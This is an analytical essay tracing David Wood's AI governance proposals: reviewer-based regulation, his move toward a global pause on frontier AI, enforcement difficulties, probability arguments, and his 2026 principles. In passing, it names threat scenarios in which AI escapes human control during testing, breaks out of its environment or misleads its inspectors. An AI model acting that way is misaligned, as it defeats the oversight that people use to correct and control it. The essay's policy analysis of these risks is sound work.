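In his draft of chapter 10, Wood considered whether civil servants, academics, judges or elected politicians should regulate, and settled on "an extended community of reviewers", with software to combine the views of large numbers of people. The reviewers would follow his 15 principles for making decisions. They would run experiments when the evidence was uncertain and break hard decisions into short "sprints" to stop them from dragging on. The disclosure rules he wanted for complexes would also apply, and people who deliberately suppressed evidence could be taken to court.

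This might work fairly well for baby monitors. Parents, manufacturers and security researchers could agree on a minimum standard, try it out and revise it. But enforcing the standard requires someone with the legal power to inspect devices, fine companies and order recalls. Wood wanted independent regulators alongside the reviewers, but his principles don't give them any specific powers.

Wood's early proposals were most precise when he wanted to spend money or loosen rules. He named the share of disease research that should go to ageing and the Canadian income experiment that governments should repeat. On existential risk, he asked for "significant resources" and "binding treaties" without naming the parties or the terms. This vagueness was excusable in 2015, when he wrote that Transpolitica's first aim was to change what politicians talked about and that "authoritative implementation plans"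 could wait for later books. *RAFT 2035* did set deadlines, with two interim actions for each goal by 2025, but its target of a 90% fall in the risk of war is a hoped-for result that gives an inspector no instructions to follow.

The gap matters most for a developer who is about to train a possibly dangerous AI. Wood's principles favour policies that people can reverse, which would count against letting the developer publish the system for anyone to copy. In this respect, the principles are more cautious than the 2015 manifesto. But neither document includes a threshold, such as a level of capability or a failed safety test, at which outsiders would have to review the work or stop it. In a November 2016 post on dw2, Wood named foresight and agility as the skills that politics needed most, and defined agility as changing plans rapidly when something unexpected happens. There is time to do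 that when a baby monitor is faulty, but there might be none if an AI escaped human control.

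## Why does Wood now call for a global pause on frontier AI?

In *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI*, an August 2025 post on dw2, Wood wrote that his views had evolved. He had been working on how to govern AGI as it comes into existence, but his biggest priority was now to pause the development and deployment of any new type of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI. The pause would be global and temporary, lasting until the world could be highly confident that any AGI it went on to build would be beneficial. Wood didn't say who would judge that or by what test.

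The change was less sudden than it sounds. In November 2024, in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, he had compared four policies towards artificial superintelligence (ASI):

- "Be careful with ASI": many organisations pursue it, and everyone urges them to take more care.
- "Restrict ASI": only one organisation in the world may build it.
- "Pause ASI": nobody may take certain specified steps towards it until it is clear how to make it safe.
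- "Pause all new AI": nobody may make any major improvement in AI until it is clear that the improvement won't lead to ASI.

Wood chose "Pause ASI" because he thought that competing developers would cut corners, and that even a single careful organisation could lose control of what it built. He thought "Pause all new AI" would be harder to win support for, because governments would have to give up the healthcare and green energy that better but passive AI might bring. He kept that option in reserve in case researchers failed to get better at predicting what new systems could do. He had therefore already favoured a pause at least nine months before August 2025, and only its importance to him relative to his other work changed.

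### The work on governing AGI

Much of that work was for the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists whose UK branch Wood co-chairs. He helped write the 22 questions for its study of AGI governance and conducted some of the interviews. The questions included what enforcement powers a treaty would need and whether some attempts to govern AGI might be counterproductive. *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) lists 55 experts and leaders whose views the project collected, though not all of them gave interviews. The project took the views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, from YouTube and the company's blog.

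The project also listed seven possible models of governance and found a weakness in each. An agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would be easy to understand but probably too static. A "Decentralized Semi-Autonomous TransInstitution" could be the most effective but would be the hardest to establish, because it combined two new concepts.

In 2023 Wood launched two related surveys through Transpolitica, *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* in June and *Anticipating AI-30* in September, in time to inform the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Participants could read each other's comments and revise their answers. Wood didn't intend either survey as an opinion poll. The surveys mainly produced a collection of comments, in which participants disagreed about nearly everything. One respondent to the June survey thought the world needed no AI more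 capable than what it already had, and should focus on using that well. Another thought a halt would make catastrophe more likely, because AI would eventually arrive at full power without the safety lessons that people learn from gradual use.

In May 2025 Wood was still promoting governance. A panel led by Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, had written a report for the former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The report proposed a global observatory to track AGI, a certification system, a framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency. Wood urged readers to lobby their foreign ministries about it, although he had said he doubted that the General Assembly would ever pay enough attention.

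The timetable in these documents may explain why he went further three months later. In 2023 the Millennium Project estimated that it would take about ten years to negotiate an agreement, design a system and start implementing it. Glenn's panel thought AGI might appear before 2030. If both estimates are right, AGI will arrive before the rules meant to govern it, unless something slows its development.

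### Governance or a pause

Wood compared the two approaches in a table, which in shortened form looks like this:

| | Govern AGI while companies develop it | Pause development |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Rules can keep pace with AI, and inspectors can verify compliance | Governments can find the will to enforce a pause |
| Benefit | Innovation continues, and society gets some rewards early | Safety researchers get more time |
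| Danger | Rules are slow or patchy, and competition undermines them | Some developers defect, or progress stagnates |
| Difficult task | Negotiating treaties and balancing national interests | Defining which research could lead to AGI |
| Precedents | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Nuclear test bans, moratoria on human cloning |

A pause is a strict form of governance, because it also needs treaties, inspectors and power over companies. Its advantage is a simpler rule, since it is easier for an inspector to find out whether a company is training a forbidden model than to judge whether the model is safe.

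Wood thinks five steps are needed to bring a pause about:

1. Show beyond doubt that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe within decades or even years.
2. Identify bottlenecks where governments can apply controls, such as large clusters of AI chips and the few companies with a unique role in making the most advanced ones.
3. Set up ways to verify compliance, including independent auditors and tamperproof systems for shutting AI down remotely.
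4. Explain how people can still get the benefits they hope for from superintelligence, more safely, under these controls.
5. Start with simple agreements between a few countries, and strengthen them as public understanding grows.

Wood's main precedent is the nuclear arms race. In the 1980s scientists warned that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter", and he believes this helped to change the attitudes of American and Soviet leaders. The comparison supports his claim that fear can make rivals cooperate. But the superpowers could agree to have fewer warheads and still keep thousands, whereas a single developer could make a pause on AGI fail. Nuclear weapons also earn no revenue for the states that hold them, while a more powerful AI model can be very profitable for its developer until it becomes dangerous.

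In *An audacious singularity analogy* (2025), Wood wrote that highlighting the dangers of AI is necessary but not sufficient. His fourth step is meant to provide the additional motivation. In 2024, he had also proposed that countries that gave up some of their AI ambitions should be guaranteed a share of the wealth from safer systems.

### The probabilities

Wood's ballpark estimates give about a 2/3 chance that the world will pause its rush towards AGI. They give a 1/12 chance that the world of 2045 will be broadly unchanged and an 11/12 chance of huge disruption of some kind.

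Let *p* be the chance of a pause, *a* the chance of a good outcome if there is a pause, and *b* the chance of a good outcome if there isn't. The total chance of a good outcome is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If campaigners raise *p* by a small amount *d*, the total rises by *d*(*a* − *b*). Campaigning for a pause therefore improves the odds if *a* is greater than *b*, whatever *p* is. Wood thinks *a* is much greater. He believes the world could reach sustainable superabundance by wisely using AI only modestly more capable than that of 2025. Building AGI might also achieve this, but he considers that very risky.

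The forecast, unlike the case for campaigning, depends heavily on *p*, which one critic put at 0.01. If, for illustration, *a* is 60% and *b* is 20%, the chance of a good outcome is about 47% with Wood's *p* and just over 20% with the critic's. Two people who completely agree that a pause is desirable could therefore still differ this much in their forecasts.

A low *p* also affects where people should put their effort. Better safety research, or rules that work during a race, would raise *b*. Each percentage point added to *b* adds 1 − *p* points to the total, which is a third of a point on Wood's estimate and 0.99 of a point on the critic's. Anyone who thinks a pause is almost impossible therefore has a good reason to keep working on how to govern AGI, a task to which Wood now gives a lower priority.

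A world in which the United States and China agree to pause is probably more cooperative than one in which they don't, and would do better for that reason too. The gap between *a* and *b* may therefore be larger than the effect of the pause itself. A badly enforced pause could even make things worse, if only careful developers stopped.

Wood explains how a pause could happen, but he doesn't show that it is more likely than not. If his five steps were independent, each would need about a 92% chance of success for all five to have a 2/3 chance of succeeding. The steps aren't independent, since progress on one would help with others, but 2/3 still looks optimistic.

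### Can anyone enforce it?

Several people who replied to Wood online thought a pause was impossible. One argued that at least some AI developers are ungovernable, so no pause could be global. Wood answered that no organisation is ungovernable given "sufficient public will and/or political will". He pointed out that powerful companies in China and the United States have complied with controls their governments imposed. He accepted that smaller laboratories would be harder to police, but said they are less likely to have enough computing power to reach a dangerous level of capability first.

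The point about companies is fair, but it assumes the political will that his critics say is missing, and that will may become harder to find. In a 2026 survey of about 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, three quarters expected non-state organisations to gain leverage over states, and almost 70% expected the leading AI companies to be the most powerful of these organisations by 2035. The companies' chief executives had already joined world leaders at the G7 summit that June to discuss how to govern AI.

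Wood's point about small laboratories holds only while dangerous AI needs enormous amounts of computing power. In 2024 he considered that better hardware and software might put it within reach of many more groups. He gave three reasons why a pause might last anyway. Specialised AI could improve monitoring at least as quickly as developers improved their methods. People who understood the danger would be less inclined to build ASI and more inclined to report those who tried. As the benefits of passive AI became clearer, countries would have something to look forward to. All three are possible, but the last two rely on persuasion, and a small group that wasn't persuaded might break the pause.

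Another reader, Bill Trowbridge, asked how anyone could tell better AI from AGI. If there is no clear line, developers will keep improving AI until they have crossed it. Wood referred him to *A Narrow Path*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI. Under this plan, governments would ban AI that can break out of its environment and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. Developers would need licences for training, computing power and applications, and would have to justify a system's safety before deploying it.

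This is a good answer in principle, because regulators can ban particular abilities and activities without agreeing on a definition of AGI, but some of the rules would be hard to apply. A regulator can count chips, but may not know whether a model can break out until somebody has built it. Programmers already use AI to help write the software behind new AI, so the regulator would also have to decide how much human involvement keeps this below "machine speed". Wood recognised part of the problem in 2024, when he warned that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly and that an AI might mislead its inspectors. He wanted urgent work on a science of intelligence that could predict a system's capabilities before anyone switched it on.

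### The cost of waiting

A pause could also lead to more deaths. In *Removing the pressure to rush* (February 2026), Wood described an argument he often hears from people who want to end ageing. They say the world should accept some risk to build a superintelligent AI, because it might be the quickest way to save the roughly 100,000 people who die from ageing every day.

The argument that a pause would delay an end to ageing is serious. If superintelligence would otherwise have ended ageing immediately, a year's delay could lead to about 36.5 million deaths. But with more than eight billion people alive, a one-year pause would save more of them than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by about half a percentage point. The case for waiting is stronger if superintelligence would take decades to end ageing, and weaker if a pause would do little for safety.

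Wood replies that this is a false choice, because existing AI and biotechnology could defeat ageing without superintelligence. He wants donors to fund experiments that combine several treatments in middle-aged mice, and predicts that success would make people less willing to gamble on AI. He calls this a hypothesis, and he has an interest in it as the part-time executive director of the foundation that runs the experiments. The foundation's first project tested four treatments together. Their effects added up but fell short of the target of at least doubling the animals' remaining lifespan. Wood said this work should complement regulation and "selective AI pauses".

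### The 2026 principles

In July 2026 Wood published *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*, a checklist for judging institutions, technologies and policies. He starts from the premises that emerging technologies could transform human life for better or worse, and that people's ability to flourish also depends on their culture and institutions. He sets out 28 principles in three groups: seven on moral standing and flourishing, eight on the honest use of evidence, and 13 on power, governance and risk.

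One principle is that people, companies, states and technical systems should face more scrutiny as they gain more power. Another is that caution should rise with the scale, irreversibility and uncertainty of the possible harm. This puts Wood somewhere between the precautionary principle and the proactionary principle he backed in 2015. He rejects both "move fast and break things" and "ban anything uncertain".

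Wood's principle on catastrophic risks provides the strongest support for a pause. Companies usually build a product, test it and then fix its faults. Wood says this isn't good enough for a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's), because it might escape during the tests. He therefore says developers must provide clear evidence of safety at the design stage. Developers currently discover many of a large model's abilities only after training it, so it is hard to see how they could meet this standard, and a regulator who applied it strictly would have to stop them.

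That adds a condition, missing from Wood's earlier proposals, that developers must satisfy before they build a possibly dangerous AI. He still doesn't say what evidence would be enough or who would assess it, and he doesn't mention a pause in the document.

Wood also wants accountable human institutions to be able to correct and constrain high-stakes systems, and ultimately to withdraw their authority. He adds that human control isn't enough if it belongs to a few unaccountable people. He had already argued in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025) that the owners of near-AGI systems could become almost as hard to restrain as a superintelligence. Even well-meaning owners might put their own security first for fear of attack by rivals.

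The same worry applies to whoever enforces a pause, because an authority that could inspect every large computing centre and shut down AI remotely would have a great deal of power. In his June 2023 survey, Wood had asked whether monitoring was possible without helping an autocrat. He suggested speed cameras as a model, since they catch archbishops and government ministers as well as everyone else. One respondent thought effective monitoring would amount to a global police state.

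Wood accepts that his principles can conflict. Preventing catastrophe may clash with respecting personal agency or with the preference for local decisions. If a researcher wants to publish a cheap way to train very powerful models, respect for their agency is a reason to allow it, but the risk of catastrophe is a reason to stop them. Wood recommends an open-minded review from several perspectives. That is reasonable when there is time for discussion, but a regulator with a deadline would need to know which principle takes priority.

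Wood also acknowledges that the organisations with the most capable AI may have strong incentives to ignore any rules that constrain them, and he treats enforcement as an open research question. His tentative ideas include computing centres run in the public interest, protected funding for regulators, and coalitions of states that still have power over companies and markets.

By September he had revised the framework in *The vital foundation*, his third version, which now had 30 principles under the headings Purpose, Evidence, Governance and Caution. He added that decision-makers should examine the downsides of inaction as well as those of action, which brings back much of the proactionary principle. Supporters of a pause would therefore have to count the cures it might delay. Wood also states the enforcement problem more bluntly, writing that ethical agreement is "no substitute for the power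 needed to uphold legitimate constraints".

In the same essay he came close to giving up the word "transhumanist". He had written in *Against Contractionism*, an earlier article for the magazine Mindplex, that he publicly identified as one. Now he listed the usual complaints about transhumanists, including that they are selfish libertarians, sellers of miracle cures and technocrats. He had spent 20 years arguing that this was unfair to many of them, but said he was "on the point of accepting that this battle is lost". He had avoided the word in 2020 because it provoked hostility, but in 2026 he conceded that too many people in and around the movement deserved the criticism. He presented his principles as "technoprogressive" instead, a word he had also played down in 2020.

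### From Wood's proposal to Congress

Wood wrote in *2026 in memes*, in November 2026, that a global pause on new frontier AI models (the most capable at any given time) was "the only reliable route to a future full of flourishing". In August 2025 he had wanted to pause only new types of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI. Taken literally, the newer wording is closer to "Pause all new AI", the option he had thought would be harder to win support for. A frontier pause would be easier to enforce, since regulators could use computing power as a rough test, but it would also stop some models that pose no special danger.

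A pause has some support in the US Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban is close to what Wood asked for in August 2025, but it would be an American law, and Wood has insisted since 2024 that any agreement must include China.
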